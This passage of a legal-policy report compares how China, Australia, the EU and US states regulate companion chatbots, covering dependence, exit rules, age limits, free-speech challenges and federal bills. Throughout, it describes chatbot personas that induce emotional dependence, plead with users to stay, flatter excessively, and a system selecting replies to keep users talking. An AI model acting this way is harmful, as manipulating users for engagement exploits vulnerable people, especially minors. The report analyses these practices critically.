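China's draft rules, 国家互联网信息办公室's *人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法(征求意见稿)* (2025), defined anthropomorphic interaction services as those that simulate human personality and interact emotionally with people. The final version covers only "sustained" emotional interaction. It also exempts customer service, work assistants, education and similar tools that don't offer such interaction. A general-purpose chatbot is therefore exempt while it helps with a spreadsheet, but may come under the rules if it becomes a user's confidant.

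The Japanese law firm City-Yuwa has translated the final text in full, as シティユーワ法律事務所's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026). These are the main duties on attachment:

| Subject | Duty |
|---|---|
| Dependence (Article 8) | Providers may not pander to users so much that they induce emotional dependence or addiction and damage real relationships |
| Manipulation (Article 8) | They may not use emotional manipulation to lead users into unreasonable decisions that harm their interests |
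| Goals (Article 10) | They may not make replacing social contact, controlling users' minds or inducing dependence a goal of the service |
| Minors (Article 14) | They may not offer minors virtual partners, relatives or other intimate relationships, and need a parent's consent to offer other companion services to children under 14 |
| Notices (Article 18) | They must tell users that they are talking to an AI, remind them of the time after every two hours of continuous use, and show a prominent warning if a user seems over-dependent |
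| Exit (Article 19) | They must stop promptly when a user asks to leave, and may not obstruct the exit by continuing the interaction |

Article 19 covers the Lyon goodbye almost exactly, and a regulator would not need to prove harm, purpose or guilt. The rule would also prohibit the "one more thing" hint, which Oregon's law probably allows. The main doubt is whether "goodnight" counts as a request to leave. Article 19 mentions closing a window, voice commands and keywords, so an operator might argue that a casual farewell is just conversation.

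Article 10 addresses the commercial incentive more directly than any law in force in the EU or the United States, because it regulates the provider's goals. It may still be easy to evade. A company in China that selected replies as Chai did could say that it wanted users to enjoy the chatbot, not depend on it. To show otherwise, a regulator would need documents in which the company treated dependence as a way to keep users.

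The Measures also require providers to get a user's separate consent before training a model on sensitive personal information from chats. Italy's privacy regulator has left this issue open in its inquiry into Replika.

#### Recognising a dependent user

The duty to warn over-dependent users is the hardest to carry out. Zhang Linghan, a law professor at the China University of Political Science and Law, told 冯 (2026) for *拟人化互动服务之变* ("Changes in anthropomorphic interaction services") that the trigger for intervention is unclear, because no numerical standard exists for when a chatbot is inducing addiction or when a user's emotions require a human to step in.

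Even a good detector of dependence would make many mistakes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20,000 of an app's million users (2%) are dependent. A detector that recognises 90% of them would warn 18,000. If it also wrongly flags 5% of the other users, it would warn 49,000 people who are not dependent, and only about 27% of the warnings would reach dependent users. That may be acceptable for a pop-up, but it would be much worse for a call to someone's family, which the Measures reserve for clear threats to life and health and for serious financial loss.

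The warning itself may also achieve little, since it only reminds users that the replies come from an AI.

Apart from the rules on crises, the Measures single out minors and older people for special protection. 董 and 汪 (2026), in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现* ("Precise regulation of anthropomorphic AI interaction services"), call this division too simple and propose considering users' mental condition as well. That would better protect a depressed 30-year-old, for example, but providers would have to collect or infer more intimate information to know who qualified.

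#### Enforcement and the withdrawal of personas

Fines under the Measures are low. Where no other law sets a penalty, a provider that refuses to correct a violation, or commits a serious one, can be fined at most 100,000 yuan (about $15,000), or 200,000 yuan if it has harmed someone's life or health. The authorities have stronger powers over market access, including the power to stop a service. App stores must check a service's filings and refuse or remove apps that break the rules. Providers must submit a safety assessment when they launch a companion service, and again when they reach a million registered users or 100,000 monthly active ones. Just Security's *China’s First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line* points out that emotional dependence is not a separate category in that assessment, although it is the main risk the rules address.

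Regulators had begun to act before July. In May, officials in Hangzhou had the companion app EchoMe withdrawn for correction after reporters found sexualised characters and a youth mode that users could skip. It had not returned by 21 July. Another app the reporters had tested, Miaowu Xiaoshouji, added identity checks but still offered sexualised characters after the rules took effect, including one described as a 16-year-old girl. In Shanghai, the internet regulator has removed 14,000 AI personas and other agents in a campaign, according to an analyst quoted by 冯. These cases mostly concern sexual content and age checks, so they are little guide to how officials will judge a persona that is merely needy.

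The largest companies responded by closing their custom personas. Tencent's Yuanbao did so in June. Doubao and Qwen, which had about 345 million and 166 million monthly users in March, followed around 15 July with less than two weeks' notice. Some users had modelled a persona on a dead relative, and others had talked to one as a lover for two years. The rule was meant to protect people who were attached to chatbots, but it caused many of them a sudden loss, at least in the short term. Doubao's owner, ByteDance, directed users to its specialist companion app, Maoxiang, and smaller apps continued to operate.

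Payment disputes also followed. *告别“赛博恋人”？* ("Farewell to 'cyber lovers'?") (程, 2026) reports a complaint from a self-described minor that an app had restricted, without prior notice, a companion persona they had paid to unlock. The Measures require providers to give notice before ending a service, but they set no minimum notice period and give users no right to transfer their persona to another service.

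Chen Liang, a law school dean, expects the rules to move companies away from maximising immersion and user loyalty (quoted in 郭, 2026, *人工智能拟人化互动服务管理新规施行*, "New rules on anthropomorphic AI take effect"). The withdrawals only partly fit that prediction. Doubao and Qwen could drop their personas because people use the apps for many other things, whereas a specialist app has to keep its users attached or change its business.

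### Australia's codes on harmful content

Australia regulates companion chatbots mainly through industry codes under its Online Safety Act. Industry bodies draft the codes, which become binding once the national online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, registers them. The codes that cover companion chatbots took effect on 9 March 2026 and require services to keep children away from sexually explicit material and from content that encourages suicide, self-harm or disordered eating. Operators may have to check users' ages if their chatbot is likely to produce such material. Penalties can reach A$49.5 million.

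The codes regulate the content a child may see but don't address how attached the child becomes. A persona that describes sex to a 14-year-old would violate them, but one that says to the same child every night that it will be lonely probably would not.

In October 2025, before these codes applied, the Commissioner used a separate power to issue notices requiring the operators of Character.AI, Nomi, Chai and Chub AI to explain how they protected children from sexual content and self-harm. The notices were not findings that anyone had broken the law. The FTC left most of these specialist companion apps out of its own study.

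The Australian government has also proposed banning chatbots that seek to create "emotional intimacy", according to TechRadar's *Australia government wants to ban AI chatbots that create ‘emotional intimacy’*, and critics have called the plan "Orwellian" censorship. Such a ban would move Australia from regulating content to regulating the relationship between users and chatbots. Its reach would depend heavily on how "seek" is interpreted. A general-purpose chatbot that became warm through training might not be covered if regulators had to prove that the operator intended intimacy, but the ban could cover many ordinary assistants if the chatbot's behaviour were enough.

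### Four different wrongs

The three systems differ most in what they treat as the wrong. The table leaves out proposals.

| Wrong | EU | China | Australia (online safety codes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falsehood | AI notice, and a ban on misleading consumers | AI notice for everyone | Not the subject of the codes |
| Manipulation | Unlawful if it is likely to cause significant harm or distort a commercial decision | Unlawful if it leads to unreasonable decisions that harm the user | Not the subject of the codes |
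| Dependence | No separate rule | Unlawful to induce, at any age | Not the subject of the codes |
| Exposure of minors | Age counts as a vulnerability | No virtual partners or relatives | No sexual or self-harm content |

Rules that target dependence suit companion chatbots best, because a person can become dependent on a persona that has never lied to them. Dependence is also the hardest wrong for regulators to measure, and China's large platforms responded to that uncertainty by removing personas from adults who may have been using them happily. Manipulation is easier to observe, since an auditor can read what the persona wrote. The EU's difficulty comes from also requiring significant harm. A legislature can prohibit one well-defined manipulative act without that requirement, as China did with its exit rule.

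The cheapest way to comply would also differ in each place. In the EU, an operator would remove pleas to stay from the cancellation process but keep the chatbot's nightly ones. In Australia, it would invest in age checks and content filters. In China, it would have to let every user leave at the first request, and a company with other products to sell might decide, as the companies behind Doubao and Qwen did, that personas were not worth the risk.

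## Can the US state laws survive free-speech challenges and federal preemption?

Federal law could undo the state limits on companion chatbots in two ways. Operators can argue that a state law violates the First Amendment's protection of free speech. Congress can also pass a law that overrides state rules on the same subject, which is called preemption.

No challenge to a companion chatbot law appears to have reached a court by early December 2026. JCOTS thought in August that it was too early to say whether one would come. The most likely challenger is NetChoice, a trade group for large internet companies that regularly sues over state social media laws. Foster (2026) announced the group's latest suit in *NetChoice Sues New York*, alongside a list of more than two dozen cases, none titled as a challenge to a chatbot law. Operators may still object to the laws, but most of the stricter rules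 begin in 2027, and the notices already in force probably cost less than a lawsuit.

An operator that waits too long to sue may fail to stop a law before it takes effect. On 7 May 2026, Minnesota enacted a ban on AI "nudification", the making of fake nude images of real people. Elon Musk's company xAI sued on 27 July, five days before the ban took effect. The court refused to suspend the ban immediately and later refused a preliminary injunction, which would have blocked it while the case continued. According to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office, in *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026), the judge wrote that a company genuinely afraid of irreparable harm would have acted more quickly. Operators could face the same problem if they delay challenging Washington's and Oregon's chatbot laws, which take effect on 1 January.

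### Whether a chatbot's words are speech, and whose

The First Amendment applies only if a law restricts or compels speech. In May 2025, at an early stage of *Garcia*, Judge Anne Conway declined to decide whether Character.AI's output was speech. The company had compared its personas to video game characters and social media posts, both of which courts have protected. Courts protect games because they communicate ideas through characters, dialogue and plot, and in Conway's view the company had not explained why words strung together by a language model do the same.

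Conway drew on a 2024 opinion by Supreme Court Justice Amy Coney Barrett about the algorithms that arrange posts on social media. Barrett reasoned that an algorithm written to remove posts with a certain message carries out a human choice. She was less sure about an algorithm that shows users whatever it predicts they will like, or a language model used in place of human judgment to determine which posts are "hateful". Conway thought Character.AI's output looked more like those last two cases.

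Free-speech groups argue that chatbot output should be protected as speech. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE) argued in its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) that developers make expressive decisions when they train and fine-tune a model, and that users add their own expression by guiding it. The digital rights group EFF warned that without protection the government could ban chatbots that criticise it. Barthold (2026) likewise argues in *AI and the First Amendment* that AI output is speech, not conduct. Matthew Bergman, founder of the Social Media Victims Law Center, disagrees and says chatbot output isn't meant to communicate a person's thoughts, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech*.

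Conway might have changed her mind later, and Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, suspects that defence lawyers read her words "at this stage" as an invitation to try again. The settlement of January 2026 ended that possibility. AEI's *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues* calls whether chatbot output is protected speech perhaps the ultimate issue in these suits, because protection would probably defeat most injury claims. OpenAI and the widow of a man killed at Florida State University are now disputing the same free-speech defence in federal court.

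EFF's example of a ban on chatbots that criticise the president is persuasive. Such a ban ought to face a constitutional test, so courts will probably protect at least some chatbot output, but that doesn't mean every sentence deserves the same protection. If someone writes a persona as a jealous vampire, the jealousy expresses that person's idea. But when a system like Chai's selects a reply to keep the user talking, the choice looks much more like the algorithm Barrett described, which gives people whatever they seem to want.

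An operator that claims a persona's pleading with users as its own expression can hardly argue, in the same case, that the pleading was an accident of training. The claim also weakens any defence under Section 230.

### The user's right to receive the words

The First Amendment protects listeners as well as speakers. Judge Conway accepted that Character Technologies could assert its users' rights, comparing it to a beer seller whom the Supreme Court had allowed to challenge a law on behalf of young male customers. This helps operators because the court doesn't have to decide whether a chatbot can be a speaker. Conway noted that a chatbot is not a person and has no constitutional rights. The operator must still show that the chatbot's output is speech.

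The free-speech argument against these laws is fairly strong for adults. Someone who pays for a romantic persona plainly wants to hear from it, and a state that banned such personas would be deciding which fictions adults may enjoy. The argument is much weaker when the user is trying to leave. A person who has said goodnight has chosen to stop listening, and a rule that bars the chatbot from pressing them to stay respects that choice.

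Minors have a right to receive speech too. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to children, partly because the state had not proved that the games cause harm.

### How strictly a court would examine each rule

If a rule does affect speech, much depends on which test the court applies:

| Kind of rule | Usual test | What the state must show |
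|---|---|---|
| Factual notice in commercial speech | *Zauderer* | The notice is purely factual and uncontroversial, serves a purpose such as preventing deception, and is not unduly burdensome |
| Limit on design that does not depend on the message | Intermediate scrutiny | The rule serves an important interest and does not burden much more speech than necessary |
| Limit on the message itself, or a compelled message outside commercial speech | Strict scrutiny | The rule serves a compelling interest by the least restrictive means |

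States usually win under the first test and lose under the third. The *Zauderer* test comes from a 1985 case about a lawyer's advertisements. A design rule may not have to pass any of the three tests if it doesn't regulate expression. A rule on cancellation buttons is arguably one example.

#### "This is an AI"

The AI notice is the easiest state rule to defend because it is factual, hardly anyone disputes it, and it guards against Thongbue Wongbandue's mistake of believing that a chatbot was a real person.

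An operator's best reply is that *Zauderer* concerns advertising, whereas a conversation with a persona is the product. A state could answer that a notice telling customers what they are buying works like an ingredients label. Even under strict scrutiny, a one-line notice at the start of a chat is about the smallest burden a state could choose. FIRE still objects to New York's AI reminders and compares them to earlier state attempts to regulate social media.

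Repeated reminders, such as Washington's hourly ones for minors, are harder to justify because no experiment has shown that they help. California's and Oregon's rules for adults are easier to defend because they require a notice only where a reasonable person would be misled.

#### A health warning

States have had much less success with health warnings. Colorado passed a law requiring social media companies to inform minors about how social media affects health and the developing brain. One way to comply was to show a pop-up after an hour's use in a day, or at any time between 10 pm and 6 am, and repeat it at least every 30 minutes. Fines could reach $20,000 per affected user.

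In its *Order Granting Plaintiff's Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado blocked the requirement before it took effect. Colorado argued that companies could choose their own wording, but Judge William Martínez replied that the problem was making them speak at all. He applied strict scrutiny and accepted that protecting children was a compelling interest, but found that the state had less restrictive options. According to AEI's *Compelling Platforms to Convey State-Sponsored Speech*, he suggested that Colorado could give minors the information itself or offer companies incentives to do so.

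Colorado defended the message as purely factual and uncontroversial. According to MediaPost's *Court Blocks Colorado Law Requiring Social Media Warning Labels*, NetChoice pointed to "intense scholarly and social debate" about social media and teenagers. Even the US Surgeon General's 2023 report mentioned possible benefits as well as a profound risk of harm. *Colorado’s Mandatory Social Media “Warning Labels” Are Unconstitutional* (Goldman, 2025) also concludes that the message did not qualify for the easier *Zauderer* test.

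Colorado argued on appeal that the law continued a long tradition of keeping commercial speech accurate (MediaPost, *Colorado Urges Court To Reinstate Social Media Warnings*). Forty-three states and the District of Columbia supported it, arguing that the law would pass even strict scrutiny (Curley 2026, *States, DC Urge 10th Circ. To OK Colo. Social Media Law*). But Colorado's attorney general dropped the appeal on 2 December 2026, according to a notice from WLF, a legal foundation that had backed NetChoice (*NetChoice v. Weiser*, 2026). The injunction therefore stands, but no appeals court has endorsed its reasoning, and judges elsewhere don't have to follow it.

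They will soon have the chance to. NetChoice has brought similar suits in three other states:

- **Minnesota.** The amended complaint, by NetChoice (2026), cites the Colorado injunction and *Chiles v. Salazar*, a 2026 Supreme Court decision in a case about talk therapy, for the principle that officials may not "command our tongues". The state asked the court in July to dismiss the case, arguing that the law regulates commercial speech (MLex's *Minnesota moves to dismiss amended US court challenge to social media warnings* (2026)).
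- **California.** NetChoice sued in October 2026 over Assembly Bill 56, as Bilyk (2026), in *‘No 1st Amend exception for CA’*, reports. It says the state is forcing services to "act as a mouthpiece" for the government, according to Law360's *NetChoice Seeks To Halt Calif. Social Media Warning Law*.
- **New York.** The suit of 13 November also relies on the Colorado ruling, according to Law360's *NetChoice Sues To Halt NY's Social Media Warning Law*.

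A warning that companion chatbots cause emotional harm would probably be at least as vulnerable. An operator could easily show that the science is unsettled, for example by citing the trial by Kirk and colleagues, which detected no effect on wellbeing. The closest existing requirement is California's standing warning that companion chatbots may not be suitable for some minors. The wording is cautious, but operators must still state a judgement about their own product.

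A notice such as "We train this character's replies to keep you subscribed" would be easier to defend than a health warning because it describes the operator's own conduct, and company records can show whether it is true. Operators would still call it a loaded description of ordinary product testing.

#### A ban on expressing romantic attachment to minors

Washington, Oregon and California forbid simulated romance with minors. Whether a chatbot violates these bans depends on what its persona says, so a court would normally apply strict scrutiny if the output is protected speech.

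Limits on sexual content are easier to defend than the laws' other provisions. In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that requires websites with a large share of sexual material harmful to minors to verify visitors' ages. The Court applied intermediate scrutiny because states may keep minors from material that is obscene for them, and the age check burdened adults only incidentally. A state could rely on that reasoning to keep minors out of sexually explicit role-play and to require age checks on apps that offer it.

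The reasoning doesn't extend to a chatbot saying "I love you", because a declaration of love is not obscene. A 15-year-old may read romantic novels and play games with romantic plots. An operator would cite *Brown* and ask why a state forbids the same words from a chatbot. It would also point to parental controls as a less restrictive way to protect children.

The state would answer that a novel doesn't address one particular child, remember that child's secrets or respond at midnight. This is a real difference, but a court would want evidence that it matters. *Brown* also involved an interactive medium, and the trial by Kirk and colleagues included only adults. The state would have a better case if it could show, perhaps from operators' own data, that romantic personas lead minors to spend money, lose sleep or hide distress from their parents.

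On present evidence, a ban on sexual role-play with minors would probably survive, while a ban on all romantic expression could be upheld or struck down. New York's second law is more vulnerable to challenge because it bars a chatbot persona from even implying that it has a personal relationship with a minor. A rule against claiming to be a child's friend restricts far more harmless speech than a rule against telling the child to keep secrets from parents.

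### Limits on time, notifications and memory

States have a better chance with rules on features that work the same way whatever the persona says. *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (Nelson, 2025) is the closest appeals court ruling. It concerns a California law that restricts personalised social media feeds for minors unless a parent consents. The Ninth Circuit largely declined to block the law, partly because whether a feed expresses anything depends on how the particular algorithm works. It did block a provision requiring platforms to hide the number of "likes" on posts by default, because that provision singled out a particular kind of content.

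By the same logic, Adam's Law's rules turning off push notifications and conversational memory for minors are probably fairly safe from a free-speech challenge, because neither depends on what a message says. Oregon's ban on rewards for minors could also survive as it applies to virtual currency, but its reference to "affirmations" again raises the question of whether the state is regulating what the persona says.

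Time limits are legally riskier. A federal court blocked Virginia's daily limits on minors' use of social media on 27 February 2026, according to DLA Piper's *Virginia's social media time-limit law for minors blocked* (2026). Adam's Law sets similar limits for companion chatbots. Parents can change the limits under both laws, so California's better argument is that a social feed carries news and other people's posts, whereas limiting a companion app cuts a child off from only one source of conversation. That argument is weaker for ChatGPT, which may also answer questions about an election.

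### Whether "excessive praise" is too vague

A law can also fail because people cannot tell what it forbids. Constitutional due process requires fair notice and limits that prevent arbitrary enforcement, and courts apply these requirements more strictly when a vague law may discourage lawful speech. Martínez did not decide the vagueness question in Colorado because he had already found a likely First Amendment violation.

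Washington's rule on praise is clearer than California's because it depends on the operator's purpose, and an operator knows what it trained the model to achieve. California's rule depends on the context, which is easier to test from a transcript but requires more subjective judgment. For example, if a 14-year-old shows a chatbot her first poem and it replies, "This is the most beautiful thing I've ever read," people could disagree about whether the praise is appropriate, since a teacher might say much the same to encourage a nervous child.

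The objection is weaker because both states require only "reasonable measures", but the operator still has to know what those measures should prevent. A cautious company facing California's penalties might train its chatbot never to compliment users.

A challenger would have trouble striking down the whole list on this ground. Some of the rules, such as the ban on simulating distress when a child wants to leave, are clear in their central cases. A court could also block the rule on "excessive praise" and keep the rest. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court made it harder to challenge a law in all its applications at once, by requiring the challenger to show that the unconstitutional applications substantially outweigh the constitutional ones. Colorado lost under that test because its warning requirement imposed the same duty on every platform. A limit on flattery would affect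 a homework assistant and a jealous boyfriend persona very differently, so courts may prefer to wait for a specific case.

### The executive order and its exception for child safety

A state law that survives every free-speech challenge could still be preempted. Valid federal law overrides state law when Congress expressly says so or when the two conflict. An executive order can override state law only if it is based on a statute.

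The December 2025 executive order that discouraged states from passing onerous AI laws did not cancel any state laws. It directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and it threatened some states' federal broadband funding. The task force would still need a legal ground, such as a conflict with an existing federal law or an unconstitutional burden on trade between states.

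The order's exception for child safety led several states to focus on minors, but it doesn't expressly shield child-safety laws from lawsuits. It appears in the part of the order about a future federal law, where it limits what the administration will ask Congress to preempt. Rules that also cover adults, such as New York's notice requirement and Washington's ban on chatbots claiming to be human, have a weaker claim even to that exception.

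### Three bills in Congress

Congress had passed no chatbot law by August 2026, when JCOTS and the Congressional Research Service reviewed the main proposals:

| Bill | What it would require of companion chatbots | Status in August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GUARD Act (S. 3062) | Accounts and age verification for AI companions, no AI companions for minors, notices that the chatbot is not human and not a licensed professional, and no sexual content or encouragement of self-harm for minors | Approved by a Senate committee |
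| SAFE BOTs Act (H.R. 6489) | For minors: an AI notice, a break reminder after three hours, crisis referrals, no claims to be a licensed professional, and policies on sexual material, drugs, alcohol and gambling | Introduced in the House |
| KIDS Act (H.R. 7757) | An AI notice, and crisis resources and a break reminder after three hours for minors, within a wider law on children's online safety | Passed by the House |

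The GUARD Act is the strictest of the three. The committee's version defines an AI companion as a chatbot that simulates a sustained relationship or emotional interaction with the user. A chatbot can meet that definition by persistently giving responses "suggesting affection or attachment" or by having a lasting persona that presents itself as a fictional character. A general-purpose chatbot might therefore count as an AI companion if its responses are too warm, and its operator would then have to remove the warmth or exclude minors. A cartoon tutor with a name and a personality might also count.

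If minors could not use AI companions at all, state rules on how companions treat minors would have little left to govern, even if the Act did not formally preempt those rules. State rules could still matter for adults and for chatbots outside the federal definition.

The First Amendment binds Congress too, and a ban on access is harder to defend than a ban on particular replies. A trial court struck down an Ohio law that only required parental consent before children under 16 could use social media. NetChoice defended that ruling before the Sixth Circuit in February 2026 and challenged Tennessee's parental-consent law in the same court, according to Bloomberg Law's *Social Media Lobby Fights to Strike Down Ohio, Tennessee Laws* (2026). In June, the U.S. District Court for the District of Nebraska granted NetChoice only part of the injunction it sought against Nebraska's Parental Rights in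 Social Media Act (*Memorandum and Order*, 2026). These cases concern access to whole platforms, so they bear more directly on the GUARD Act than on a state rule about chatbots pleading with users. The government could argue that a companion app offers a child less speech of public importance than a social network does, but *Paxton* would help it only with sexual content.

The SAFE BOTs Act would require less of operators but preempt more state law, because it would block state laws that cover the same matters. It would probably replace Washington's hourly AI notices for minors with one notice and a break reminder after three hours. State crisis protocols for minors would also be at risk.

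The bill's effect on state limits on simulated attachment is less clear. As JCOTS summarises it, the bill has no rule on flattery, guilt or simulated distress. Washington State could argue that its ban on emotional manipulation covers a different matter, while an operator would say that the matter is the safety of minors who use chatbots, which Congress has dealt with. On the operator's reading, the bill would remove the main state restrictions on simulated attachment without replacing them. It would, however, order and fund a four-year study of how chatbots affect minors' mental health.

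Of the three bills, the KIDS Act has advanced furthest. Its chatbot provisions resemble those of the SAFE BOTs Act, and neither bill restricts a persona's displays of affection. If the KIDS Act set only a minimum standard, it would add little in states that already require notices, but it would cover children in the others. If the final text also barred states from going further, children in Washington, Oregon, New York and California could lose more protection than they gained. Washington's and Oregon's laws take effect on 1 January 2027, and any of the three bills not enacted by the time this Congress ends on 3 January will lapse.
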